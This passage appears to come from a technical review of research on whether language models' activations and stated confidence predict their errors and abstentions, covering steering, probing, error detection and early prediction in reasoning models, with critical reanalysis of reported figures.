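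In the regression with all the predictors, confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of difficulty, features of the question's text, or how easily relevant Wikipedia text could be found. The difficulty control is strong for GPT-4o because it comes from that model's own repeated answers. The text control is weaker because it used ten numbers per question, which captured only 23% of the variation in the text representations.

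Even so, confidence leaves much of GPT-4o's abstention unexplained. On a measure of fit where 0 means no better than predicting from the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction, confidence alone scored 0.11 and all the predictors together scored 0.14.

The other models declined at very different rates. In the table below, accuracy on answered questions is calculated from the reported shares of right and wrong answers. The paper's text gives accuracies of 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen, which don't match those shares.

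| Model | Accuracy with no abstain option | Abstention rate | Accuracy on answered questions | Confidence at which it declined half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose by only about five percentage points. If it had given the same answers as in Phase 1, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. A model can therefore use its confidence to decide when to decline and still decline many questions it would have answered correctly.

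### Steering a model towards answering or declining

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could access. They built the vector from Phase 2 activations at the last token of the prompt. For each question that Gemma had answered correctly, they calculated a margin between the most probable real option and the abstain option:

$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

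They averaged the activations for 25 questions with high margins and subtracted the average for 25 with low margins. They then added the resulting vector to the activations for 500 other questions, or subtracted it from them. The largest change was 6% of the activation's usual length, far smaller than the changes in the experiments on unknown names.

Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it declined 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push. This small difference is consistent with the modest benefit of abstention in Phase 2.

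The researchers then used mediation analysis, which tries to divide a cause's total effect among the routes by which it acts. One route was a shift in confidence, which they measured as the change in the best real option's probability minus the change in the abstain option's probability. The other was a change in policy, meaning a change in how likely Gemma was to decline at a given confidence in its best real option. With steering strength as the cause, the usual decomposition is

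$$c = c' + a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2$$

The total effect on abstention, $c$, was −0.82. The effect through shifted confidence, $a_1 b_1$, was −0.55, or 67.1% of the total, and the effect through changed policy, $a_2 b_2$, was −0.22, or 26.2%. The remaining effect is $c'$.

These percentages aren't shares of a whole, because the remaining effect was −0.32 and the three parts add up to −1.09. The researchers note that the parts needn't add up when a yes-or-no decision is modelled this way. When they controlled for question difficulty, the figure for shifted confidence was 71.0%, so difficulty doesn't explain that effect.

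### Instructions about when to decline

Phase 4 changed the instructions without altering the activations. The models were to judge privately how likely their answer was to be correct and to answer only if that probability was above a threshold $T$, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose. Its confidence from Phase 1 still predicted its decisions, with a standardised effect of 1.09, compared with 1.03 for the threshold. Adding confidence to a regression that used only the threshold raised the measure of fit from 0.11 to 0.24.

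A model that followed the instruction perfectly would switch from answering to declining when the threshold passed its confidence. With confidence $C$ in percent, the fitted switching point for GPT-4o was approximately

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

At 80% confidence, GPT-4o switched from mostly answering to mostly declining at a threshold of about 46%, so it declined at least half the time at thresholds between 46% and 80%, where it should have answered. The switching point was about 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek. All four models were more cautious than the instruction required at this level of confidence, and DeepSeek followed it most closely.

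With the original prompt, Gemma declined less than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma therefore follows such a threshold only with suitable wording, though the change in wording doesn't explain why its confidence predicted which questions it declined.

The evidence doesn't establish Kumaran and colleagues' claim that the threshold mainly changed the models' policy and left their underlying confidence intact. They measured Phase 1 confidence in separate runs without a threshold in the prompt, so the threshold couldn't have changed it. The option probabilities in Phase 4 did incorporate the instruction. GPT-4o's abstention correlated at −0.91 with its confidence in Phase 4 and only 0.11 with the threshold. A better test would read a confidence signal from a model's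 activations while the threshold is in the prompt.

### Activations just before the answer

The researchers also recorded Gemma's activations in Phase 1 at the colon after "Answer", when it had processed all four options but had not yet chosen. Linear probes at layer 37 accounted for 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence ($R^2 = 0.58$). This is unsurprising because the option probabilities come from the same position. By the last layer, $R^2$ rose to 0.74.

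The same activations predicted verbal confidence with an $R^2$ of 0.39. This result is more informative because the verbal ratings came from a separate run, in which the researchers showed Gemma its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Some of what determines the later rating is therefore already present in the activations before Gemma answers.

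Verbal confidence was worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones in all four models, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 against 0.63 to 0.75. But adding verbal confidence improved predictions of abstention in every model, even after the researchers controlled for calibrated confidence, difficulty and text features. Verbal confidence and abstention seem to share information that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

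A correctness probe on Gemma's activations had an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as Gemma's calibrated confidence. After the researchers controlled for both confidence measures, the probe's output no longer helped predict abstention. This is evidence against the idea that Gemma relies on a hidden, more accurate estimate of its correctness when it declines.

Activations at the last token of the question, before the options, predicted almost none of the variation in either kind of confidence. Activations at the end of a question did predict correctness in the trivia experiments, but those questions were open-ended and varied widely in difficulty. Here the questions were all intended to be hard, and confidence in a choice depends on which wrong options accompany the right one. The result therefore applies to confidence in a multiple-choice answer and doesn't rule out a pre-answer signal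 from the question alone in other settings.

### Confidence or the decision to decline?

The steering experiment is the main evidence that confidence causes abstention, but the steering vector may partly encode the decision to abstain. The researchers selected questions using a margin that includes the abstain option. In the high-margin group, the best real option had an average probability of 0.64 and the abstain option had 0.12. In the low-margin group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma was close to declining. The difference between the groups could therefore include a tendency to abstain as well as low confidence in the answer.

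Gemma had answered every question in both groups correctly, so the vector doesn't simply contrast answering with declining or right with wrong. The researchers also balanced which of the four option numbers Gemma had chosen. But answered questions can still differ in how close the model was to declining, as the probabilities of the abstain option show.

The mediation analysis doesn't resolve the problem, because its measure of shifted confidence also includes the abstain option. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it declined exactly when the abstain option was more probable than every real answer. Anything that changed its decision had to change the difference between the abstain option's probability and the highest probability among the real answers.

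Suppose a vector did nothing except make the abstain option more probable. Without steering, the best real option had an average probability of 0.37 and the abstain option had 0.25. If the vector raised the abstain option to 0.50, the combined probability of the real options would fall from 0.75 to 0.50, and the best one would fall to about 0.25. The measured shift would be (0.25 − 0.37) − (0.50 − 0.25), or −0.37. Under this analysis, that shift would count as a loss of confidence even though the vector had acted only on the choice to decline.

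Kumaran and colleagues also point out that steering worked best in the middle of the network, around layer 31, and take this as a sign that the model represents confidence before it computes its output. However, a model could also make its choice in the middle layers. In multiple-choice experiments by Wong and colleagues, probes on the middle layers of two other models could already predict which option each model would select.

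The study's best evidence that confidence matters comes from Phase 1, which had no abstain option. Confidence in that phase predicted later abstention in all four models, and difficulty explained little of the relationship. However, this is a correlation, and the steering experiment used a different vector from the one Phase 1 would have produced.

Gemma's Phase 1 activations also contained information related to abstention that neither confidence measure captured. After the researchers controlled for both measures, the activations still predicted Phase 2 abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Controlling for the probabilities of all four options lowered this only to 0.75. The researchers don't know what this information is. It could reflect how well any of the options seems to fit the question, which would matter in Phase 2 because the prompt warned that there might be no correct answer. The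 steering vector could have changed this information along with confidence.

The experiment therefore shows that a small change along one direction can control whether Gemma declines, and that this direction is related to confidence, but it doesn't isolate confidence as the cause. A more direct test would build the vector from high- and low-confidence answers in Phase 1 and apply it in Phase 2. The researchers used Phase 2 activations so that the vector would come from the setting where they applied it, but this made it harder to separate confidence from the decision.

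### Models that rarely decline

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of their analyses because it declined only 4% of the Phase 2 questions. Forty or so abstentions would have given them little to model. Their finding that confidence predicts abstention in every model they analyzed therefore applies only to models that decline fairly often.

A model can contain information about its likely errors and still answer nearly every question, perhaps because its training or the prompt does little to encourage declining. The trivia correctness direction worked best on trivia in Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the same model.

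Models also differ in how often they decline open-ended questions about people. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), models often declined to describe little-known people and almost never declined for famous ones, but one group of models wrote a confident biography every time.

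## What does a model work out about its answer only after writing it?

Before a model answers, its activations can at most indicate how likely it is to get the question right. Once it has written an answer, they can also depend on which answer it gave. *CALIBER* (2026) writes the two estimates as

$$p_{\text{question}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $z$ is any written reasoning, $\hat{y}$ is the answer, and $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of samples and gives the same wrong answer in the other 40%. The best estimate from the question alone is 0.6, but an ideal estimate made after the answer would be 1 or 0. How close a real model comes to this ideal depends on what it computes from the finished answer.

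### When confidence forms, and from what

A model could produce its verbal confidence in two ways. It might compute a rating only when asked, by going back over the question and answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as it finishes writing, store the result in its activations, and retrieve it when asked.

A confidence rating can be based on first-order or second-order confidence, two terms from decision neuroscience. First-order confidence is read from the same signal that selected the answer, and the natural measure of that signal in a language model is the token log-probability. Second-order confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the answer, which can draw on other information. If a model places Hungerford in Wiltshire with a probability of 0.8, its first-order confidence is high. A second-order evaluation could still find that "Hungerford" and "Wiltshire" are a poor match, much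 as people who can't recall a name can still recognise that a suggested one is wrong.

A stored rating could be first-order, since the model might just store its log-probabilities, and a rating computed on request could be second-order. Kumaran and colleagues therefore studied timing and content separately, mostly in Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. Their prompt showed Gemma a question and its own answer, followed by a line break, instructions to rate the answer with one of ten phrases, and finally "Confidence:". Because attention is causal, the line break's activation can't depend on the instructions that come after it.

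### Changing the signal at the line break

Steering at the line break raised or lowered Gemma's stated confidence, depending on the direction of steering, and had the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, where Gemma produces the rating, worked best at layers 30 to 35. This order fits a signal that forms at the line break and reaches the colon later. Steering also worked at the last token of the answer, but not at the first.

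Patching gave the same order. Restoring the activation at the line break recovered the most at layer 25, about a quarter of the lost confidence. Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. Near-complete recovery is expected there because the colon's last activation directly determines the rating. Mean ablation at either position partly disrupted the ratings, again at earlier layers for the line break than for the colon.

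The swap experiment tested whether the model's activation at the line break encodes confidence or only the content of the answer, which the model could evaluate later. Replacing this activation on a high-confidence question with one from a low-confidence question lowered the model's stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts peaked at layer 26 and were larger than the general disruption caused by swaps between questions with the same confidence, so the activation seems to encode more than the answer's content.

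### Tracing the route to the rating

If Gemma computed its rating on request, it would have to attend from the final colon to the question and answer. The researchers tested this by blocking attention between chosen positions and counting how often the first token of the rating changed. They used the original prompt and a much shorter one that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Prompt | Attention blocked | Ratings changed |
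|---|---|---|
| Short | From the colon to the token after the line break (control) | About 10% |
| Short | From the colon to the question and answer | About 10% |
| Short | From the colon to the line break | About 21% |
| Short | From the line break to the answer | About 20% |
| Original | From all later tokens to the line break | 20% |
| Original | From all later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
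| Original | The same, but the line break could still read that token | 20% |

Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, which is strong evidence against the idea that the model computes the rating from scratch at the colon. In the short prompt, blocking the line break's attention to the answer had the most effect around layers 22 to 28, and blocking the colon's attention to the line break had the most effect around layers 30 to 36. The signal therefore seems to travel from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

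The line break isn't the only route, though. In the original prompt, cutting it off from all later tokens changed only a fifth of the ratings, while cutting off the last answer token changed half. Blocking only the connection between the line break and the colon had no effect in that prompt, perhaps because the signal could pass through the hundred or so tokens between them. The researchers describe stored confidence as the dominant mechanism in the settings they tested, but accept that other mechanisms may contribute.

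They found that the line break played a similar role with ratings from 0 to 100, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small. But ablating the line break in Magistral had no effect, probably because the written reasoning held other copies of the information.

These experiments show that the signal forms before the request for a rating, but not that it forms whenever a model answers a question. The prompt began with a statement that Gemma would see an answer it had given earlier, which might trigger an evaluation. Gemma also had the rating instructions in its context when it first wrote the answers. A better test would measure the signal in ordinary conversations that never mention confidence or a previous answer.

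### More than token probabilities

To find out what the stored signal contains, the researchers summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including their average, minimum and variance. Together, these summaries accounted for only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The line break's activations at layer 40 accounted for a further 38%.

This counts against the simplest first-order account, in which the model reports how probable its answer's tokens were. But those log-probabilities cover only the wording the model chose, and a broader first-order signal could also include the probability it gave to answers with other meanings. The result is therefore evidence that the model evaluates its answer separately, but not proof. The extra information also didn't make the ratings more accurate than average log-probability, which separated right from wrong answers with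 an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

### What this implies for the pre-answer signal

The researchers also steered, patched and ablated at the colon just before the answer, with no detectable effect on stated confidence. Linear probes at this colon accounted for about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break. (The second figure is higher than in the log-probability comparison, probably because the two analyses penalised large weights differently.)

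So the model's stated confidence doesn't seem to come directly from its pre-answer signal. A probe could predict errors accurately from that signal, and the model could still express certainty when asked later.

The pre-answer signal may still affect behaviour. In the abstention experiments, Kumaran and colleagues changed how often the same model declined to answer by steering it just before its answer. In the verbal confidence experiments, the answer was already in the prompt, so steering before it couldn't change the answer. In normal use, a pre-answer signal could influence which answer the model gives, and the later evaluation would then reflect that answer.

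### Which errors the model notices

A second-order signal could disagree with the answer the model has just given, so it might help the model notice mistakes. In the error-detection experiments, published in April 2026, Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N" as a reply. About three quarters of the answers were right.

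Gemma confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but it also confirmed 68% of its wrong ones. (The paper's counts, 540 flagged errors out of 1,764, imply 69%.) At these rates, about five in six of the answers it flagged as wrong were in fact wrong.

A first-order system could flag errors too, by rejecting answers it had produced with low probability. If Gemma worked this way, token log-probabilities should predict which of its wrong answers it flags. Their AUROC was only 0.481, about chance, compared with 0.737 for the verbal confidence Gemma had stated earlier. An appendix gives 0.530 and 0.703 for what seems to be the same comparison, which leads to the same conclusion. Gemma's stated confidence and its verdict apparently share a source that the log-probabilities don't capture.

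A probe at the line break after the answer predicted Gemma's verdict on wrong answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.958. This prompt contained only the question and the words "Your answer:" before the answer, so it gave Gemma less of a cue to evaluate the answer than the earlier prompt did. Gemma appears to have largely settled on its verdict before it reads the request for one. However, the researchers trained this probe to predict the verdict, not whether the answer was right. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with correctness.

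They also compared the verdict probe with one that predicted how often Gemma answered a question correctly across 20 samples. The probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.007), which the researchers took as evidence that the verdict signal isn't a stand-in for question difficulty. That inference is weak because probes with perpendicular weights can still give similar scores. For example, if two numbers in an activation always rise and fall together, one probe could use the first and the other the second. Comparing the probes' scores across questions would have been more informative.

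In another experiment, Gemma judged wrong answers written by GPT-4o for 1,929 of the questions. It accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers. This gap doesn't establish that Gemma is biased towards its own answers, because the questions differ. Gemma's own wrong answers come only from questions it got wrong, while GPT-4o's were mostly for questions Gemma could answer, and knowing the right answer makes a wrong one easier to reject.

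### Which errors the model can fix

The researchers then asked Gemma for the answer it believed was correct. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had confirmed. In both groups, only about a third of the new answers were correct.

Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, stated confidence didn't predict which new answers would be correct (AUROC 0.524), and neither did a combination of confidence, log-probabilities and the strength of the verdict (0.475). A probe at the line break scored 0.614, which is slightly better than chance given an uncertainty of about ±0.04 (from a standard approximation). A classifier using only text lengths and word frequencies scored 0.585 on whether second answers were correct, but the paper doesn't say whether that figure covers the same 856 answers.

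On this evidence, the paper's claim that the signal encodes whether the model "has the knowledge to fix" an error is too strong for trivia. The probes did better on revisions of GPT-4o's wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, but there they could succeed by detecting whether Gemma already knew the answer. They also scored 0.862 on classifying how two sentences relate, but a probe trained on either this task or trivia was close to chance on the other (0.477 and 0.547). If the model represents which errors it can fix, it doesn't seem to do so along one direction that works across tasks.

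### Correctness or willingness to commit

The stored signal might be less an estimate of correctness than a measure of how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, collected answers and stated confidence from four models that answered without written reasoning. In a later step, each model chose whether to show its answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran then calculated how much better stated confidence predicted that choice than it predicted correctness:

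$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

For ratings chosen from a list of phrases, the difference was between 0.05 and 0.26 in all eight combinations of model and question set. For calibrated log-probabilities, the median difference was 0.02.

This alone doesn't show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. As Kumaran points out, a model that withheld every answer below some confidence level would produce the same pattern. So the study removed the part of stated confidence that log-probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the models' choices, but it predicted correctness at close to chance level. Some of that drop is expected, since the removed part contained much of the information about correctness, but the remainder must contain something else that matters for the choice.

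In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, activations just after the answer also predicted the later choice, along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for correctness. If the stored signal mostly reflects readiness to commit to an answer, it would help explain why Gemma confirms so many of its wrong answers.

### Using the later signal to train an earlier predictor

Even an imperfect post-answer signal could be useful for training. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027; preprint July 2026) compared models' confidence before and after solving factual, logical and mathematical questions. Each model first estimated its chance of success, under instructions not to solve the problem. It then answered and estimated the chance that its answer was correct.

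The later ratings were usually better, though often only slightly. AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.08 in the five open models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79 on mathematics but fell from 0.77 to 0.70 on logic. The large gain on mathematics is plausible because a model can learn a lot from working through a problem.

For the open models, Kale also trained probes on activations at the end of each request for confidence. The later probe, called the teacher, learned from correctness labels and gave every answer a probability $t_i$ of being right. A second predictor then learned to estimate the teacher's score from the activations before the answer, by minimising

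$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (\hat{c}_i - t_i)^2$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is its prediction for question $i$. Once trained, this distilled predictor doesn't need an answer. Methods that do need one cost about 2.2 to 2.5 times as much to run.

The table gives the average AUROC for the five open models.

| Questions | Probe before the answer | Distilled predictor | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
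| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the distilled predictor closed 58% of the gap on factual questions, 72% on logic and 53% on mathematics. The paper reports 66%, 59% and 32%, which don't follow from the averages.

The distilled predictor has no access to the answer the model will write, so it minimizes squared error by predicting the average teacher score for questions with similar activations. With a perfect teacher and unlimited data, that average would equal the chance of a correct answer, which an ordinary probe trained on labels would also learn. The distilled predictor's advantage therefore probably comes from better training targets when data is limited. If a model gets two questions right, both have the label 1, but the teacher might score them 0.95 and 0.55, and the distilled predictor can learn from that difference.

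Kale describes the method as efficient because distilled predictors were better calibrated than ordinary pre-answer probes when both were trained on just 25 examples. The comparison is uneven, since the distilled predictors' teacher had already learned from the full set of labels. Distilled predictors also transferred to other question sets of the same kind, given enough training examples. With 500, the average calibration error for Llama 3.1 8B on a new set was 0.280, compared with 0.305 for the ordinary probe. But distillation gave no consistent improvement when predictors were trained on one kind of question (factual, logical or mathematical) and tested on another.

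## Does the signal appear before a long chain of reasoning?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens. For these models, "before the answer" can mean the end of the prompt, when the model has written nothing; some point during the reasoning; or the last token before the final answer, when the model has usually finished its solution.

The point at which a probe reads a model's activations matters a great deal. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations immediately before its final answer to mathematics problems. On competition problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.75 for token log-probabilities. Those activations could depend on a complete written solution, so the result doesn't show that anything in the model predicted success when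 it first read the problem. Part of the score may also come from combining problems from two contests of different difficulty, since a probe could do fairly well by telling the contests apart.

### Why mathematics is harder to predict than recall

When a model recalls a fact, it does much of the computation while processing the question, so a probe at the end of the question can read some of the result. At the end of a mathematics problem, most of the computation is still to come. The model may choose a bad method, make an arithmetic error, or correct one. A direction that reflects whether a fact is available for recall would contain little information about these later steps, which may be why the trivia direction was nearly useless on GSM8K.

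Randomness also limits any prediction from the question alone. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. A probe that output exactly these success rates would have an AUROC of only 0.74, because it couldn't separate failed attempts from successful ones on the same problem. If the model always solved the first half and never solved the second, such a probe would score 1.0.

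*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found many of these in-between cases in two small reasoning models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. Bulut took 148 starting points from which the first four attempts had given mixed results, and ran four more attempts from each. From 55 of them, the model succeeded in three to five of the eight attempts. The same prompt can also lead to success or failure depending on how long the model may reason. Among problems that Ministral didn't solve almost immediately, the share it could solve from scratch rose from 0% with a limit of 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192. For Gemma, the share stayed at 10–12%.

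### Forecasts that are mostly fixed in advance

Sarfati and colleagues mainly studied forecasting, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict real events. A typical question asks where a court hearing will take place, and the prompt usually includes five news articles. The model reasons, then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right.

The researchers trained probes to predict whether the answer would be right, combining the activations at all tokens up to a chosen position. A probe that stopped at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The final probe, which also covered the reasoning, scored 0.756, and the model's stated confidence scored 0.758. An appendix reports that the probes improved as they covered more of the reasoning, but judging by these figures, the improvement must have been small.

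The articles may explain part of the early signal. The model was right on 86–94% of questions when an article mentioned the correct answer, and on 26–33% when none did. If about a tenth of prompts mention the answer, which roughly fits the model's overall accuracy of 37%, a probe that detected only whether the answer was mentioned would have an AUROC of about 0.62. The probes must have detected something else, but it could be a property of the question that a text-only classifier would also find.

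The researchers then tested whether the forecast was fixed early. They gave a larger, 32-billion-parameter forecaster an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer at once. This immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning for 67% of questions in the main test set, and for 64% and 56% in two newer sets. Two batches of reasoned answers would also disagree sometimes, so reasoning doesn't account for every mismatch. Reasoning hardly changed stated confidence, and it raised accuracy on the main test set by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and left it unchanged in 72%.

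An early answer can therefore be fixed and wrong. The spread of the model's candidate answers gives some indication of which ones to trust. Sarfati and colleagues took the eight most probable immediate answers, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, and calculated the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Two candidates with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give an entropy of 0.50, and eight equally likely candidates give 2.08. The researchers divided the test questions into thirds by entropy.

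| Spread of immediate answers | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

They conclude that reasoning helps only in the middle group, but the high-spread group gained the same four points. With about 100 questions in each group, these gains are too uncertain to compare.

They also trained a small classifier on the entropy and related measures to decide when the model could skip its reasoning. This cut the number of generated tokens by 30–47% and kept accuracy within about one point of full reasoning. But skipping the reasoning on every question in the main test would have lowered accuracy by only about two points. The classifier still did better than skipping reasoning at random or following a rule based on stated confidence.

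Forecasting may be a special case because reasoning can't produce the missing evidence. If the articles don't indicate where a hearing will be, more reasoning won't reveal it, whereas a model can often solve a mathematics problem using only the problem itself. The results give this explanation some support, since the immediate and reasoned answers agreed least often on the question set whose prompts had no news articles. But they still agreed on more than half of those questions, so the articles can't be the only reason forecasts are fixed early.

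### Predicting the answer without predicting whether it is right

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, also tried to skip unnecessary reasoning. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to write an explanation and then choose an answer. They trained a linear probe at the last token of the prompt to predict that choice. If the probe was confident enough, they used its prediction instead of having the model write a response.

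They drew on conformal prediction to decide what counted as confident enough. This method turns a classifier's outputs into predictions with a known error rate. In its standard form, researchers run the classifier on calibration questions whose labels they know. Each question's score is one minus the probability the classifier gave the right label, so a high score means a poor prediction. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the method accepts every label with a probability of at least 0.3. For a new question with probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, it returns the first two labels.

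The set of labels returned for a new question then contains the right one with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee holds for any classifier, though a poor one returns larger sets. It requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as when all are drawn at random from one pool. The guarantee no longer applies if the new questions are of a different kind. It is also an average over all questions, so accuracy can be below 90% on the questions where the method returns a single label.

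Ashok and May needed exactly that last property, and they used a different rule to get it. They chose the lowest cut-off $q$ at which the probe's confident predictions were at least 90% accurate on validation questions:

$$\frac{\text{number of correct predictions with top probability} \ge q}{\text{number of predictions with top probability} \ge q} \ge 0.9$$

This rule is sensible, but the standard proof doesn't cover it, despite the paper's claim of a provable guarantee. A cut-off that only just passes on the validation questions can fall short on new ones. In a test of whether the model would follow a required output format, confident predictions were as little as 84% accurate.

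The method still cut the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average across 27 datasets, including multiple-choice questions, sentiment and topic classification, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points. Probes trained on other datasets of the same kind saved 81% but lost 2.3 points of accuracy on average. Many of these tasks need little reasoning. A reader can easily tell whether a film review is positive, so a classifier that sees only the text could probably also predict many of the model's answers.

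The probes did slightly worse when the model wrote longer outputs, although the correlation was only about −0.06. A more important limit is that the probes Ashok and May trained to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong performed close to chance. The activations at the end of the prompt can therefore be enough to predict which option the model will choose, but not whether that option is right. The correctness probe for Gemma 3 27B was also weak on hard multiple-choice questions.

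### Problem difficulty and reasoning effort

Mathematics is a better test of early prediction because reasoning can change the outcome substantially. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes directly on mathematics and programming problems, using activations recorded after the prompt and before any reasoning. One of their models was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model with low, medium and high effort settings.

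They first compared difficulty for humans, measured by students' results, with difficulty for the model, measured by the share of its attempts that succeeded, on problems from a school mathematics contest. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate. Probes can apparently read how hard a problem is for students more easily than how often the model will solve it.

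The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B as it reasoned for longer. The AUROC figures are for predicting whether the model's most common answer in five attempts was right, averaged over three mathematics datasets. The correlations are with the model's success rate on the contest problems. The text-only classifier used word frequencies.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Probe AUROC | Text-only AUROC | Probe correlation | Text-only correlation |
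|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that more reasoning makes the success signal in the activations harder to read. But the text-only classifier's predictions also got worse, and the probe's correlation stayed 0.15 to 0.19 higher than the classifier's. A simpler explanation is that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict from the question by any method. The model solves more of the problems that look hard, and its remaining errors may depend more on what happens in a particular attempt.

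The correlations are firmer evidence than the AUROC figures because they come from nearly 3,000 test problems. One of the three datasets behind the AUROC figures, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, and the model got just two wrong at high effort. A nonlinear probe brought the AUROC at high effort back to 0.76, but its correlation with the success rate was only 0.11, so it did not reliably recover a hidden signal.

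On programming tasks, the linear probe for GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.71, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for prompt length alone. Even moderate signals like these can help in choosing a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to one of five models or effort settings. On the MATH dataset, this routing matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost.

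Training a model to reason doesn't seem to strengthen the early signal about difficulty. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, trained difficulty probes at the last token of the prompt and found that they worked no better on reasoning models than on matched ordinary ones. The two kinds of model differed in how their activations changed during generation, most clearly on competitive programming problems.

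The first part of the reasoning may not add much either. Bulut predicted success from the problem's difficulty level, its topic and simple features of its text, with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of reasoning raised this to 0.85, but the interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17. The test had only 17 problems, so it can't rule out a useful signal.

In a larger set of solutions by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe scored 0.85 at the fourth token of the reasoning but only about 0.55 from the 32nd token on. The high early score disappeared in comparisons between attempts at the same problem, so the probe was probably detecting information about the problem, which faded from the latest token's activation as the model wrote.

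### Checking answers along the way

The signal is stronger once the reasoning contains an answer to evaluate. Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and check it or try another method. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used such words to divide the reasoning into chunks. Another model extracted the intermediate answer from each chunk and marked it right or wrong. The researchers then trained a small probe, often a linear one, on the activation at the chunk's last token.

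For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probes' AUROC on new problems from their training dataset ranged from 0.67 on logic problems to 0.84 on MATH. Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but less reliably between logic and mathematics. On MATH, a probe trained on logic problems had an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.19, compared with 0.84 and 0.03 for a probe trained on MATH.

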